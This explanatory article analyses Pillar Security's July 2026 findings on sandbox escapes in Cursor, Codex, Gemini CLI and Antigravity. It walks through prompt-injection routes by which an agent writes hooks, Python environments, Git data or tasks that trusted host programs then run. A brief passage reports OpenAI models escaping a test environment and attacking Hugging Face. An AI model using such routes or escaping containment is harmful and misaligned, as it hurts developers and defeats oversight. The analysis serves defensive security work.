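# Sandbox escapes in AI coding agents: the July 2026 findings on Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity

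## What is a coding agent's sandbox, and what do the makers say it does?

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands to carry out a task. Cursor is a code editor that includes one. OpenAI makes Codex, and Google makes both Gemini CLI, which works in a text terminal, and Antigravity, a larger development environment. Developers commonly run these tools on their own computers and point them at one project folder, called the workspace. Each tool can confine the agent's commands in a sandbox, which is a set of limits on what those commands can read, write and connect to. The operating system enforces these limits. The host is everything on the computer outside the sandbox, including the developer's other programs, files and passwords.

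On 20 July 2026 the company Pillar Security published seven findings about Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity under the title "The Week of Sandbox Escapes". A sandbox escape is any route by which a confined agent causes an effect on the host that the sandbox exists to prevent, even if the sandbox itself stays intact. In almost all of Pillar's cases it did stay intact, and the agent wrote or reached something that a trusted program outside the sandbox then acted on. How far that counts as a failure depends on what the sandbox is for and what its makers had promised.

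### Why a developer's computer is exposed

A coding agent runs commands on the developer's machine, so it can do more harm there than a chatbot that only answers questions. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, a paper on confining agent code under Linux, note that a single task may start dozens of commands a minute, including package installations, test runs and short scripts that the model has just written. Often no human has reviewed the code. It runs on the same machine as the developer's editor, source code and SSH keys (the files that log a developer in to remote servers), and many developers keep passwords for cloud services on the same disk.

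Even without an attacker, an agent can mistakenly delete a database, ship broken code or leak a secret, as Haugland, Ani Betts and Yash Gaitonde of Cursor point out in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (2026).

Attackers can also influence the agent, because it reads text written by strangers. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a project's documentation or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Models are prone to this because they receive both the user's request and the material to work on as text, with nothing that reliably separates the two. The attacker needs only a document that the agent will open, not a password or prior access to the machine. CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google's Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* made this point about Antigravity in April 2026.

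Wang and Zheng say the danger is greatest when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, all at once. A legitimate step in a coding task often needs all three. They conclude that confining a single process cannot separate the three, so even a flawless sandbox of the usual kind would leave part of the problem unsolved.

### From approval prompts to sandboxes

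The simplest protection is to ask the developer before every command. Haugland argues that this works only for a while, because people stop reading the prompts carefully as they pile up. This is called approval fatigue, and it defeats the purpose of asking for approval. It gets worse when an engineer has to switch between requests from several agents running in parallel.

Lists can cut the number of prompts. An allowlist permits only what it lists, while a denylist permits everything except what it lists. Antigravity has offered both for terminal commands. Google's *Agent Modes / Settings* describes one setting in which the agent automatically runs only the commands on the user's allow list, and another, called Turbo, in which it automatically runs every command except those on the deny list.

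Cursor first used an allowlist. In *Agent Sandboxing*, the announcement that came with version 2.0 of the editor, Cursor explained that broad entries, even for some commands that look harmless, gave the agent more permissions than the company wanted. It decided to let commands run without a prompt and have the operating system restrict what they could reach, rather than build a much finer list.

An approval prompt depends on a person's attention, and a written instruction depends on the model following it. A sandbox depends on neither. Zed's *Sandboxing*, the documentation of a rival code editor, explains that the operating system blocks any attempt to break the restriction, whether or not the agent follows instructions. The same limits therefore apply even when a prompt injection has succeeded.

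Sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, according to Haugland, and by February 2026 a third of requests on supported platforms ran with the sandbox. Both figures are Cursor's own, and the post gives no method for either. The first measures convenience, since it counts interruptions rather than harmful commands the sandbox stopped. The second means that two thirds of those requests still ran outside the sandbox in February, though the sandboxed share may well have grown since. On 29 May Cursor made a new mode, Auto-review, its recommended default. This mode runs shell commands in the sandbox whenever it can, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*.

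OpenAI gives the same reason for the sandbox in Codex. OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes two controls that people easily confuse. The sandbox limits what a command is technically able to do, and the approval policy sets when Codex must stop and ask before going further. Codex does not ask when it stays within the limits.

It is reasonable to let commands run inside the sandbox without a developer looking at them, but safety then depends more on the sandbox. Developers used to at least glance at each command, even when they were tired of checking.

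### How the operating system confines a command

To open a file or use the network, a program makes a system call, a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which carries it out or refuses it. A sandbox adds rules for the kernel to check these requests against. The coding tool sets the rules and runs the agent's command under them. Any programs the command starts inherit the same rules. OpenAI says this includes version control, package managers and test runners when Codex launches them.

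On macOS, Cursor uses Seatbelt, which Apple introduced in 2007 and deprecated in 2016. Deprecation means that Apple discourages new uses, but Chrome still relies on it. According to Haugland, Cursor first writes a profile, a set of rules in Seatbelt's policy language. It generates the profile at runtime from the project's settings, the company administrator's settings and a file in which the user lists things the agent should not see. Cursor then runs the command under this profile, and the kernel can refuse particular system calls, as well as reads or writes to particular files and folders, for the command and everything it starts.

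Linux has no single equivalent, so Cursor combines two mechanisms. Landlock lets the kernel restrict which parts of the disk a process may read or change. Seccomp filters system calls by type, and Cursor uses it to block those it considers unsafe, whatever file they concern. A seccomp filter can detect that a program is trying to open a file, but it has no easy access to the path, so it cannot distinguish a source file from a private key. To hide files that the user has excluded, Cursor places a second layer over the workspace and replaces each of those files there with a copy that Landlock makes unreadable. Finding and replacing these files is the slowest part of the procedure. If the Linux kernel is too old to support this setup, Cursor goes back to asking for approval.

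Codex once had much the same design. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, found that it used Seatbelt on macOS and, on Linux, Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to block network access. On Linux, Codex now uses seccomp with bubblewrap, a small launcher that gives a command its own restricted view of the file system, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Anthropic's Claude Code also uses Seatbelt and bubblewrap when it runs locally, as Willison (2026) noted in *How we contain Claude across products*.

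Most of Windows's built-in sandboxing mechanisms suit web browsers and do not support general developer tools, Haugland explains, so Cursor runs its Linux sandbox inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux within Windows. OpenAI built a native Windows sandbox, which it wanted to work without administrator rights. Its first prototype gave the sandbox its own identity, which Windows could use to decide where a command might write. Gemini CLI also has a native Windows option. Google's *Sandboxing in the Gemini CLI* warns that this option lowers the security label on the files it needs to write, and that the label stays lowered after the session ends.

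When the kernel refuses a request, the command fails and the agent receives an error. Early versions of Cursor's agent kept retrying the same command, so Cursor rewrote the error output to include the restriction responsible and, in some cases, a recommendation to request wider permissions. The user can then skip the command, run it once without the sandbox, or add it to the allowlist. According to Cursor's *Terminal*, commands added to the allowlist run immediately and outside the sandbox from then on.

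The rules apply to the agent's command and any processes it starts, directly or indirectly, but not to programs the developer had already started. Those programs, such as the editor, still run with the developer's full rights and can open the same project folder.

### Why the tools do not simply use a separate machine

Containers and virtual machines offer stricter separation. A container gives a program its own set of files and, to a degree, its own view of the system, while a virtual machine simulates a whole computer with its own kernel. Haugland reports that Cursor considered both for macOS before settling on Seatbelt. Containers would have limited the agent to programs built for Linux, which is of little use to someone building a Mac application. Virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory. Cursor also considered App Sandbox, Apple's system for programs in the Mac App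 Store, but would have had to sign every program the agent might run. Programs the agent had written or altered could then have inherited the trust that macOS places in Cursor.

Wang and Zheng give figures for the delay, though for Linux. In their comparison, a container from Docker, the most common container system, takes about 300 milliseconds to start, a microVM (a small virtual machine for one task) about 100, and light launchers such as bubblewrap about 30. They were promoting a faster tool of their own, so the exact values call for a little caution, but the order of magnitude is still informative. At thirty commands a minute, starting a fresh container for each would add nine seconds of waiting to every minute of work. A tool could avoid much of this by keeping one container open for the whole session, and Google offers containers as an option in Gemini CLI.

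The objections concern work on the developer's own machine. Both companies use the stronger separation in their cloud services, where OpenAI runs tasks in isolated containers that it manages and Cursor gives each agent a dedicated machine.

### What the makers promised

For local work, the agent may usually change what is inside the workspace, while the host is protected. The four tools apply this rule with different strictness, and in two of them the user has to switch the sandbox on. The table shows how the makers described the sandboxes before the July findings.

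| Tool | On by default? | Where sandboxed commands may write | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Yes, on supported systems | Workspace and temporary folders, except some protected files | Blocked, except for sites that the settings allow |
| Codex | Yes | Workspace and temporary folders, except some protected folders | Off |
| Gemini CLI | No | Project folder (default macOS profile) | Open (default macOS profile) |
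| Antigravity | No | Working directory only, in Secure Mode | Limited |

Cursor told users from the beginning that a sandboxed command can read files throughout the file system, except those the user has excluded. A command may therefore be able to read a private key, but the network block keeps it from sending the key out. Gemini CLI's default profile on macOS restricts writing but allows most other operations, including network access, so it protects the host from changes much more than it protects the developer from theft.

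OpenAI made the strongest claims. It calls the sandbox "the boundary that lets Codex act autonomously" without unrestricted access to the machine, and tells developers that they are not merely trusting the agent's intentions, since the agent is "operating inside enforced limits". Its security documentation describes an "OS-enforced sandbox". The same documentation makes a narrower promise about one approval mode, in which Codex runs "only known-safe read operations" without asking. That promise depends on OpenAI's judgement of which commands are safe, and the operating system plays no part in that judgement.

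Cursor promised an environment that "blocks unauthorized file access and network activity". In later documentation it makes the slightly more modest claim that sandboxing lets Cursor run terminal commands "without giving them full machine access". There it also warns that Auto-review, the mode in which a second model reviews calls that cannot run in the sandbox, is "not a security boundary" because that model makes mistakes. Cursor gives no such warning about the sandbox, so a reader could fairly conclude that the sandbox is the security boundary.

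Google said Gemini CLI's sandbox provides "a security barrier between AI operations and your environment". Google also warned that sandboxing "reduces but doesn't eliminate all risks", and advised users to choose the most restrictive profile that still lets them work.

Antigravity's promises are harder to determine because Google used several overlapping settings. One is terminal sandboxing. DeepakNess's blog post *Antigravity's new Terminal Sandboxing is here* quotes Google's description of it as "kernel-level isolation for terminal commands executed by the Agent", which protects the system from unintended modifications. At launch it worked only on macOS, through Seatbelt, and was off by default. Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI*, a tutorial for the command-line version, still lists the sandbox setting as off.

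Secure Mode is the other, and it matters most for a cautious user. CyberScoop, reporting on a flaw Google had already patched, described it as Google's highest security setting for its agents, which runs all commands through a sandbox, throttles network access, and bars the agent from writing code outside the working directory. The unofficial guide *Google Antigravity* summarises Google's wording as "Restricted external access" and "Enhanced security controls", which is vague. Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE* tells newcomers to pick "Review-driven development" instead, in which the agent asks for review.

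Users on Google's forum mention a "strict mode", which may be the same thing. It blocks file access outside the workspace, and svenknobloch, in *[Feature Request] Allowlist for non-workspace file access in strict mode*, complained that this stopped the Rust programming language's tools from working, since they keep their files elsewhere. From version 2.1.1, released on 22 June 2026, strict mode also makes the agent ask before it accesses certain sensitive folders, according to a reply to Erick_Joseph in *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?*.

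The blogger DeepakNess first took terminal sandboxing to mean that nothing outside the current folder was at risk and that it was safe to give the agent full access. In an update to the same post, DeepakNess reports turning the feature off after it kept prompting for the same repair command. One blog post proves little about users in general, but this one shows that a user may trust a sandbox further than its design justifies, or find it too irritating to keep.

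Willison, a programmer who often writes about these tools, complained in May 2026 that sandboxing products are "rarely thoroughly documented", which makes it hard to know how much to trust them. Cursor and OpenAI had at least named their mechanisms and described the default limits, so researchers had specific claims to test.

The exact wording of a maker's promise also affects how a flaw enters the public record. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, and CVSS is the standard score, from 0 to 10, for a vulnerability's severity. If a maker considers some behaviour to be outside what it promised the sandbox would prevent, it may see no vulnerability to record, even if the effect on the developer's computer is the same.

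## What did the researchers find, and what kind of evidence is it?

In their overview, *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Eilon Cohen, Dan Lisichkin and Ariel Fogel (2026) report that they found and reproduced the flaws "over several months" at Pillar Security. They also described each flaw in detail in its own post, one a day. The overview summarizes the research and advises companies that buy coding tools, with a list of questions to ask the makers. Its main claim is that an agent's reach extends beyond its own process to "everything the agent can write that the host later trusts".

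### The seven findings

The table uses a few technical terms. Git is the system most programmers use to track versions of their code. A daemon is a background service that carries out requests from other programs, often with broader permissions than those programs have. A hook is a command that a tool runs automatically at a set moment, such as when the agent finishes its turn. A Python virtual environment is a folder that holds a project's own copy of the Python programming language.

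| Finding | Tool | Boundary that failed |
|---|---|---|
| macOS sandbox rules | Antigravity | The rules allowed whatever they did not list, which left a way to run programs outside the sandbox |
| Docker | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | The agent could reach a powerful daemon outside the sandbox |
| Python environment | Cursor | An editor extension outside the sandbox ran a program that the agent had altered |
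| Git folder | Cursor | Rules that protected Git's files by location missed some, and an editor extension acted on them |
| Git command | Codex | A list of safe commands went by the command's name and took no account of its options |
| Hook | Cursor | Cursor ran hooks from the workspace outside the sandbox |
| Editor task | Antigravity | The host ran a task that the agent had written in the workspace |

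Three of the seven flaws affect only Cursor, two affect only Antigravity and one affects only Codex. The Docker flaw affects Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI. In total, Cursor has four flaws, Codex and Antigravity have two each, and Gemini CLI has one.

Three of the nine pairs involve the same daemon, so the pairs are not nine independent pieces of evidence. Gemini CLI is on the list only because of that daemon, so the research provides much less evidence about Gemini CLI than about Cursor, even though the press usually named the four tools together.

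### Four failure modes

Cohen and colleagues sort the findings into four "repeatable failure modes". One is a sandbox that works as a denylist, as Antigravity's macOS rules did. Another is a list of safe commands that identifies commands by name, as in the Codex finding. A third, shown by the Docker flaw, is a privileged daemon that can do things for the agent that the agent isn't allowed to do itself.

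The other four findings (the Python environment, the Git folder, the hook and the editor task) belong to the remaining mode, in which a project's configuration is executable code. Projects have long contained files that tell a computer how to build, test or launch them. The agent can write these files, and a program outside the sandbox later acts on them.

The strength of the evidence that each failure mode recurs therefore varies. The researchers found configuration that acts as code four times in two tools, and the daemon problem affected three tools at once. They found only one failed denylist and one failed list of safe commands. Both kinds of failure may well be common, but showing that would take evidence from outside this series.

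The categories also overlap a little. Cohen and colleagues classified Git's configuration as executable configuration, and an editor extension did act on it. But the agent could reach it only because Cursor's path rules had missed a variant, and a gap in a list of protected places closely resembles a denylist failure.

Cohen and colleagues report that "in almost every case" the agent did not have to break the sandbox, because it only had to write something that a trusted program outside would act on. A trust handoff is the point at which the outside program acts on what the agent wrote or asked for. The four configuration findings fit Cohen and colleagues' description exactly, and the Docker flaw fits if a request to a daemon counts as something written. They do not say which cases were exceptions, but the most likely is the macOS finding, where the gap was in the sandbox's own rules.

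### What a demonstration can establish

A working demonstration is good evidence that an escape route existed. One reproduced escape is enough to refute the claim that an agent confined to its workspace cannot affect the host, however rarely the escape would succeed in practice. NIST's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, provides some confirmation from outside Pillar by describing the hook flaw in similar terms. By Pillar's own account of the makers' replies, none of them denied that a flaw existed.

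NIST published that entry on 15 June, five weeks before Pillar's overview, and it covers only versions of Cursor before 3.0.0. So the seven findings describe the tools at various times during Pillar's research, not the set of versions a developer would have installed on 20 July.

Pillar's overview gives no success rates, which is a serious gap. For an attack of this kind to work, the model has to follow the hidden instructions, and then the outside program has to act on the result. Ordinary software tends to behave the same way each time, but a language model may follow a planted instruction in one session and ignore it in the next. When another company, Forever Security, demonstrated an attack on Cursor's built-in browser in October, Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) noted that the attack depends on the model and "doesn't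 work every time". Pillar's overview has not even a general caveat like this, and a route that worked in half of all attempts would look the same in its table as one that worked once in two hundred.

Cohen and colleagues ask of any system which controls are deterministic and which depend on how the model behaves. They give no numbers to answer this for the seven findings, and they don't specify in the overview which models they used or how often they tried.

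It is also unclear how Pillar chose the four tools, how many others it examined and how many attempts failed, so the findings can't be used to rank the tools. Cursor has the most findings, but Pillar may simply have spent more time on it, or Cursor may have more helpful features that read project files. Cursor's sandbox is also on by default, while Gemini CLI's and Antigravity's are not. Users who run a tool without a sandbox are not safer, even though sandbox escapes don't affect them.

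A tool's absence from the table also doesn't show that it is safe. The October research found vulnerabilities in GitHub Copilot, VS Code and Claude Desktop, none of which Pillar had listed as affected.

Seven demonstrations are not enough to support two of Pillar's broader claims. The first is that "most sandbox designs have not caught up" with coding agents. The demonstrations cover only four tools from three companies, and it is unclear how these were chosen, so they cannot establish what is true of most designs, although the products are prominent and their makers had thought about the problem. The second is that there are "thousands more to come". This may be right, but Cohen and colleagues give no estimate to support the figure.

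The overview contains no data on real attacks either, and mentions no victims or cases in which a criminal used one of these routes. Pillar later described the findings as "real world examples", which is fair in that the products are real and people use them, but the phrase doesn't mean that anyone was attacked.

Pillar also sells a product for developers' computers that records what an agent wrote, which program outside the sandbox read it, and whether that program then ran something. Cohen and colleagues write that every escape in the series produces the sequence this product looks for. Among other questions, they recommend asking the makers what record a tool keeps when a trusted helper runs something the agent wrote, which closely matches what Pillar's product does.

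Pillar's commercial interest gives little reason to doubt that the flaws existed, since the makers could check them and had no motive to confirm false ones. It gives more reason for caution about the framing and the proposed remedy, because Pillar benefits if customers conclude that built-in sandboxes are not enough and that something else must monitor what they miss. Cohen and colleagues report no test of how well their product catches such sequences, or how many false alarms it raises on a machine where editors read project files all day. However, they also recommend changes the makers could make without buying anything from Pillar, such as sandbox rules that deny by default.

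### What the press made of it

TechRadar covered the research on 21 July in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026), a headline that continued "showing they aren't as secure as they claim to be". Neither half of the headline quite matches Pillar's claim. "Easy" describes how often an attack succeeds or how little effort it takes, and Pillar had published nothing on either.

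The second half depends on what each maker had claimed. It is somewhat justified for Cursor, which had promised an environment that blocks unauthorised file access, and for OpenAI, which had written of "enforced limits". It is less justified for Google, at least for Gemini CLI, because Google had warned users that the sandbox reduces risks without eliminating them. Cohen and colleagues compare the tools with the boundary "that developers expect", but developers can expect much more than the documentation promises. TechRadar's subheading was closer to the research because it was about what happens if a component outside the sandbox reads the agent's output.

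Other outlets erred in the opposite direction. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* said the researchers got out although "they never touched the sandbox itself". That omits Pillar's "almost" and fits badly with the macOS finding. Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* reported that the researchers call this a fundamental trust issue rather than a classic sandbox escape. This is a fair reading of the argument, although Pillar put "Sandbox Escapes" in the title.

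The timing caused a different confusion. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Italian site Punto Informatico, in *Fuga dalla sandbox*, presented Pillar's study as confirmation of OpenAI's account. Pillar encouraged the connection when Ziv Karliner (2026), in *Our Week of Sandbox Escapes Had Seven Real World Examples*, a post on the company's blog, counted the OpenAI incident as the eighth example.

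Both cases show that a sandbox may fail to contain an agent. OpenAI's models found a hole in their test environment and went on to attack another company, Hugging Face. In the attacks that Pillar warns about, somebody plants instructions in a project, and the agent then does things that its sandbox mostly permits. Pillar's findings are therefore not evidence about whether a model would try to escape on its own initiative, and the Hugging Face incident does not make it more likely that planted instructions would work against Cursor.

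### Is "escape" the right word?

In most of the sandbox escapes Pillar reported, the operating system's kernel enforced every rule it had. A developer who took "escape" to mean that the agent had defeated those checks might wait for Apple to repair Seatbelt, when the program that needs to change is the editor or one of its extensions. Cohen and colleagues are more careful in the text than in the title, writing of "sandbox escapes and boundary bypasses" and conceding that several findings "were not classic process breakouts".

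Still, security specialists have used the word broadly for years. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques. Its entry *Escape to Host* (2021) defines the technique as breaking out of a container or virtual machine to reach the host. That definition sounds narrow, but the examples include an attacker who reaches the host through the container system's own management service, much as in Pillar's Docker finding. The corresponding entry in a separate catalogue for AI systems adds the case of an attacker who changes an agent's configuration so that its tools run on the host instead of in the sandbox.

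Google's reward programme for reporting flaws in the Chrome browser defines a sandbox escape by its outcome. Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program FAQ* says the category that includes sandbox escapes covers bugs that let malicious code run in a process outside the sandbox and bugs that get round the sandbox's protections. Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* count an attacker's code running in one Android component as an escape simply because that component has no sandbox. The Antigravity task would qualify by this test, because code the agent wrote ran on the host. However, Google wrote these rules for a browser, where many of the bugs make the outside process malfunction, whereas the trusted programs in Pillar's findings mostly worked as designed.

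Cursor's case is the most telling because the official record also uses the term "sandbox escape". GCVE's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026), a copy of the public entry for the hook flaw, is titled "Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via Claude hook configuration" and refers readers to Cursor's security advisory. NIST also writes that the flaw "could allow sandbox escape".

"Escape" is therefore a defensible description of the result, though it fits some of the findings less well. NIST notes that the dangerous hook could come from a file the agent had created or from a malicious workspace. If the hook was already in the project when the developer opened it, no confined program had to get anything out of the sandbox. The Codex flaw was in the list of commands that can skip approval, which is separate from the operating system's limits, so "bypass" describes it better.

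## How can an agent that stays inside its sandbox cause code to run outside it?

The sandbox restricts the agent's commands and the programs those commands start, but not the editor, its extensions or the background services already running on the developer's computer. An agent can therefore obey every rule and still cause code to run outside the sandbox by getting one of those other programs to run it. The agent can write a file that the program will act on, which worked in Cursor and Antigravity, or send the program a request, which worked in Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI.

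### Running, writing and host trust

Cohen and colleagues divide a sandbox's boundary into three layers. Direct execution is what the agent's own process can run. Workspace writes are the files the agent can create or change. Host trust is what programs outside the sandbox later do with those files.

Kernel rules work well for execution and writing because the agent's process makes the request and the kernel can refuse it. They don't cover host trust, where an editor or extension acts on a file the agent wrote. The editor or extension runs with the developer's full rights, and no sandbox rule applies to it.

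A program trusts a file, in this sense, when it acts on the file's contents without checking who wrote them. This need not be deliberate. The extension's programmers may never have considered that the file's author could have fewer rights than the extension.

Cohen and colleagues argue that restricting an agent's writes to the project does not prevent it from affecting the host, though people assume it does. Software projects are full of files that other programs use to decide what to run. The restriction would be almost enough for a folder of photographs, since few programs run anything because of what a photograph contains.

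The scheme covers only files. To cover the Docker finding, the third layer must also include what outside programs do at the agent's request.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer permissions induces to use its broader permissions on their behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) took the idea from an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive debugging information. The compiler also collected statistics about how people used the programming language, and Tymshare had given it permission to write files in the compiler's own folder so that it could save the statistics.

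The company's billing records were in the same folder. One user told the compiler to write its debugging information to the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission, and the debugging information overwrote the billing records.

Hardy attributes the accident to the compiler having authority from both Tymshare and the user who had started it. It needed Tymshare's authority only for the statistics, but it had no way to specify which authority the operating system should apply to a particular file.

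Hardy also asks who was to blame. The code that wrote the debugging information was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose. To notice the problem, somebody would have had to re-examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Something similar happened in code editors, although the change there was the addition of a program with fewer rights instead of an extra permission. For example, an extension might look for a project's copy of Python and run it. When every program on the computer had the developer's full rights, a malicious program that could alter that copy could also run its own code directly, so it gained nothing by going through the extension. A sandboxed agent that could write to the same folder lacked those rights, so it could use the unchanged extension to run code outside the sandbox by altering the copy of Python.

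The comparison isn't exact. Tymshare's user ran the compiler and gave it a file name, while in the four configuration findings the agent only leaves a file, which the editor later reads during a routine job for the developer. The editor also has only the developer's authority, so it would have had no narrower authority to choose even if it could have told the operating system which one to use. The Docker flaw is closer to Hardy's story because the agent makes its request directly.

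A later paper, Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, formally defines what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks. It relates this to information-flow integrity, roughly the requirement that untrusted data should not influence trusted actions. On that view, it matters little whether the untrusted data arrives as a request or as a file in a folder. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* applied Hardy's idea to AI agents in January 2026, before Pillar published, and predicted that agents would multiply "confusable deputies".

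### Why project files are often instructions

Cursor and Antigravity are both built on Microsoft's Visual Studio Code. That editor runs a lot of other software on the developer's behalf, as Dias (2021) explains in *Workspace Trust*. Installing a project's packages, compiling it and testing it all run code from the project. Less obviously, the editor may run a preparatory task before it launches the developer's program, and that task can include a step unrelated to building the program. A small edit can also make the editor load a linter, a tool that checks code for mistakes and style, from the project folder instead of the one the developer installed.

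*Workspace Trust*, Visual Studio Code's documentation for the same feature, lists more cases. A project's settings can contain the path of a program to run. Opening a terminal can run code that depends on the folder's contents. Most extensions run code for the user, and some could do harm if a setting pointed them to an unexpected program. A project's tasks are part of its source code, so everyone who copies the project receives them.

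Like Microsoft's editor, Zed will not do certain things until the user trusts a project. Its *Worktree Trust* feature has a similar list, which includes applying the project's settings, tasks and debugging configurations, and starting language servers, which are helper programs that analyse code in a particular language.

Developers want all this because it lets a whole team build, test and check a project in the same way without setting up each computer by hand. *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo Based Attacks* (Visual Studio Magazine, February 2026) reported that a team member known as Tyriar argued that running code based on a folder's files is inherent to the editor's purpose, since autocompletion, compiling and testing all depend on it. Tyriar added that turning off automatic tasks would not be enough, because a user who trusted a malicious folder would still be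 exposed.

Some files can also make Git run code. Certain settings name programs for Git to run, and a repository (a project that Git tracks) can have hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at events such as a commit. Git's developers warn in the manual against running most Git commands on a repository whose Git data comes from an untrusted source. Git does not copy these settings and hooks when a developer clones somebody else's repository, which helps protect the developer from code a stranger has put in them. An agent weakens this protection because it works on the developer's own disk and may be able to write the settings and hooks there directly.

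Git has no general way to tell whether a repository is trustworthy. Jeff King, one of its developers, pointed out in 2017 that nothing on the disk shows this when a repository arrives in a compressed archive. He was replying to someone who had imagined a user on a shared computer planting a command in a repository's settings and then asking an administrator to look into a fault. The administrator's own copy of Git would run the command with the administrator's rights, making Git a confused deputy like the compiler in Hardy's example.

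Visual Studio Code relies on the developer to decide whether a folder's authors are trustworthy because, as Dias explains, the editor cannot determine where code came from or whether it is malicious. Until the developer decides, the editor uses Restricted Mode, which disables or limits features that might run the project's code.

When a developer trusts a folder, that trust covers files added later, including any an agent writes. According to Visual Studio Code's documentation, Restricted Mode also disables agents, so an agent can work in that editor only where the developer has already allowed project files to determine what runs. Pillar and the makers disagree about whether responsibility passes to the developer when they trust a folder.

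### An example in steps

The table shows each step of a hypothetical case in a generic editor. In this case, the sandbox lets the agent read and write inside the workspace, and the editor runs a program named in one of the project's files.

| Step | Who acts | With what rights | Sandbox rule broken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An attacker hides an instruction in a project's documentation and publishes the project | Attacker | None on the developer's computer | No |
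| 2. The developer opens the project and gives the agent a routine task | Developer | Full rights of the developer's account | No |
| 3. The agent reads the documentation, and the model follows the hidden instruction | Agent | Sandboxed | No, the agent may read the project |
| 4. The agent writes a file that names a program to run | Agent | Sandboxed | No, the agent may write in the workspace |
| 5. The editor reads the file during a routine check | Editor | Developer's | No, the rules do not cover the editor |
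| 6. The editor starts the program that the file names | Editor | Developer's | No |
| 7. The program changes files elsewhere on the computer | New program | Developer's, inherited from the editor | No, although the sandbox exists to prevent this effect |

The trust handoff happens in steps 5 and 6. If the agent had started the same attacker-chosen program itself, the program would have inherited the sandbox's rules, and the kernel would have blocked the change in step 7. Because the editor started it, the program ran with the editor's permissions, outside the sandbox.

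Step 5 can also happen some time after step 4. The file stays in the project when the agent stops, so the editor may not act on it until the developer next opens the folder. A developer who watched the agent closely would have seen it create a file, which coding agents do routinely. The harmful command would not appear in a record of the commands the agent ran.

### Hooks, Python, Git and tasks

The hook finding follows this pattern most directly. Cursor ran hooks in both its own format and that of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, found that the sandboxed agent could write a Claude Code-format hook into the workspace. When the agent finished its turn, Cursor's hook runner ran the hook's command with the developer's rights, without asking for approval of that command. If the agent had tried to run the same command itself, Cursor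 would have applied the sandbox and its approval rules.

The public entry for the flaw, CVE-2026-48124, lists "persistence across turns" as a possible consequence, according to the copy published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. A hook that stays in the project can run again at the end of later turns, even after the agent has finished with the document that misled it.

Cohen attributes the flaw to compatibility. A company adds support for another tool's settings so that customers can switch easily, but its security rules still mainly cover its own settings folder. The added settings can also start programs, but they don't get the same protection.

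In the Python finding, the agent's code ran outside the sandbox through Microsoft's Python extension, which comes with Cursor. When a developer opens a project, the extension looks for virtual environments and runs the copy of Python in each one to check its version. Lisichkin (2026), in *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, found that the agent could replace that copy with a program of its own, which the extension then ran outside the sandbox.

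According to NVD's *CVE-2026-73217* (2026), which the US government's vulnerability database published on 11 August, the replacement could run any command on the host with the user's rights, change files outside the workspace and launch applications. The entry covers Cursor on macOS.

Lisichkin also has direct evidence that Cursor's extension process, which runs outside the sandbox, started the altered copy of Python. That copy recorded which process had started it, and the records date from 16 February 2026, five months before publication.

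The Git finding involves two trusted programs, Cursor's Git extension and Git itself. Cohen (2026), in *Git directories do not have to be called .git*, found that the agent could create a repository with its Git data in a location that Cursor's rules did not protect. That data could include a setting that named a helper program. The extension automatically detected the new repository, trusted it because it was in the workspace, and had Git check its status. Git trusted the settings because they were in the repository, so it ran the helper with the developer's rights.

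Cohen's demonstration opened Calculator as a harmless sign of success. In earlier tests the sandbox had blocked the agent from opening Calculator directly, so a program outside the sandbox must have opened it.

In Antigravity, the agent wrote a task into the workspace, and the development environment later ran it on the host, outside the sandbox.

The three Cursor cases differ in how unusual the agent's action would look. Developers constantly ask agents to set up Python environments, and creating a Git repository isn't unusual either. Agents have less reason to write hooks, so Cursor could restrict that with little loss. A rule against changing Python environments would interfere with ordinary work much more often.

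### Why Cursor's list of protected files was not enough

Cursor's developers already knew that a file in the workspace could affect the host. Haugland's February 2026 post about the sandbox includes part of the macOS rules, which stop the agent from changing certain files even inside the workspace. The rules protect Visual Studio Code's project settings folder, most of Cursor's own settings folder, the file that lists what the agent must not see, and Git's main configuration file and hooks in their usual location. Most of these rules would have little point unless some program outside the sandbox acted on the files.

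The list leaves out some subfolders of Cursor's settings folder, such as those for rules and skills, presumably because agents have legitimate work to do in them. The agent can therefore still write there. Haugland writes that even basic test and build steps often need unexpected permissions, and that a naive sandbox would block them.

Pillar's three configuration attacks on Cursor each bypassed the list in a different way. Cursor protected its own settings folder but also accepted hooks from a location that another tool uses. It protected the usual location of the Git configuration, but Git lets a repository keep its data under another name. The Python extension recognises a virtual environment by the files inside it, whatever the folder is called, so an attacker can avoid any list of forbidden folder names by choosing a different name, as Lisichkin points out.

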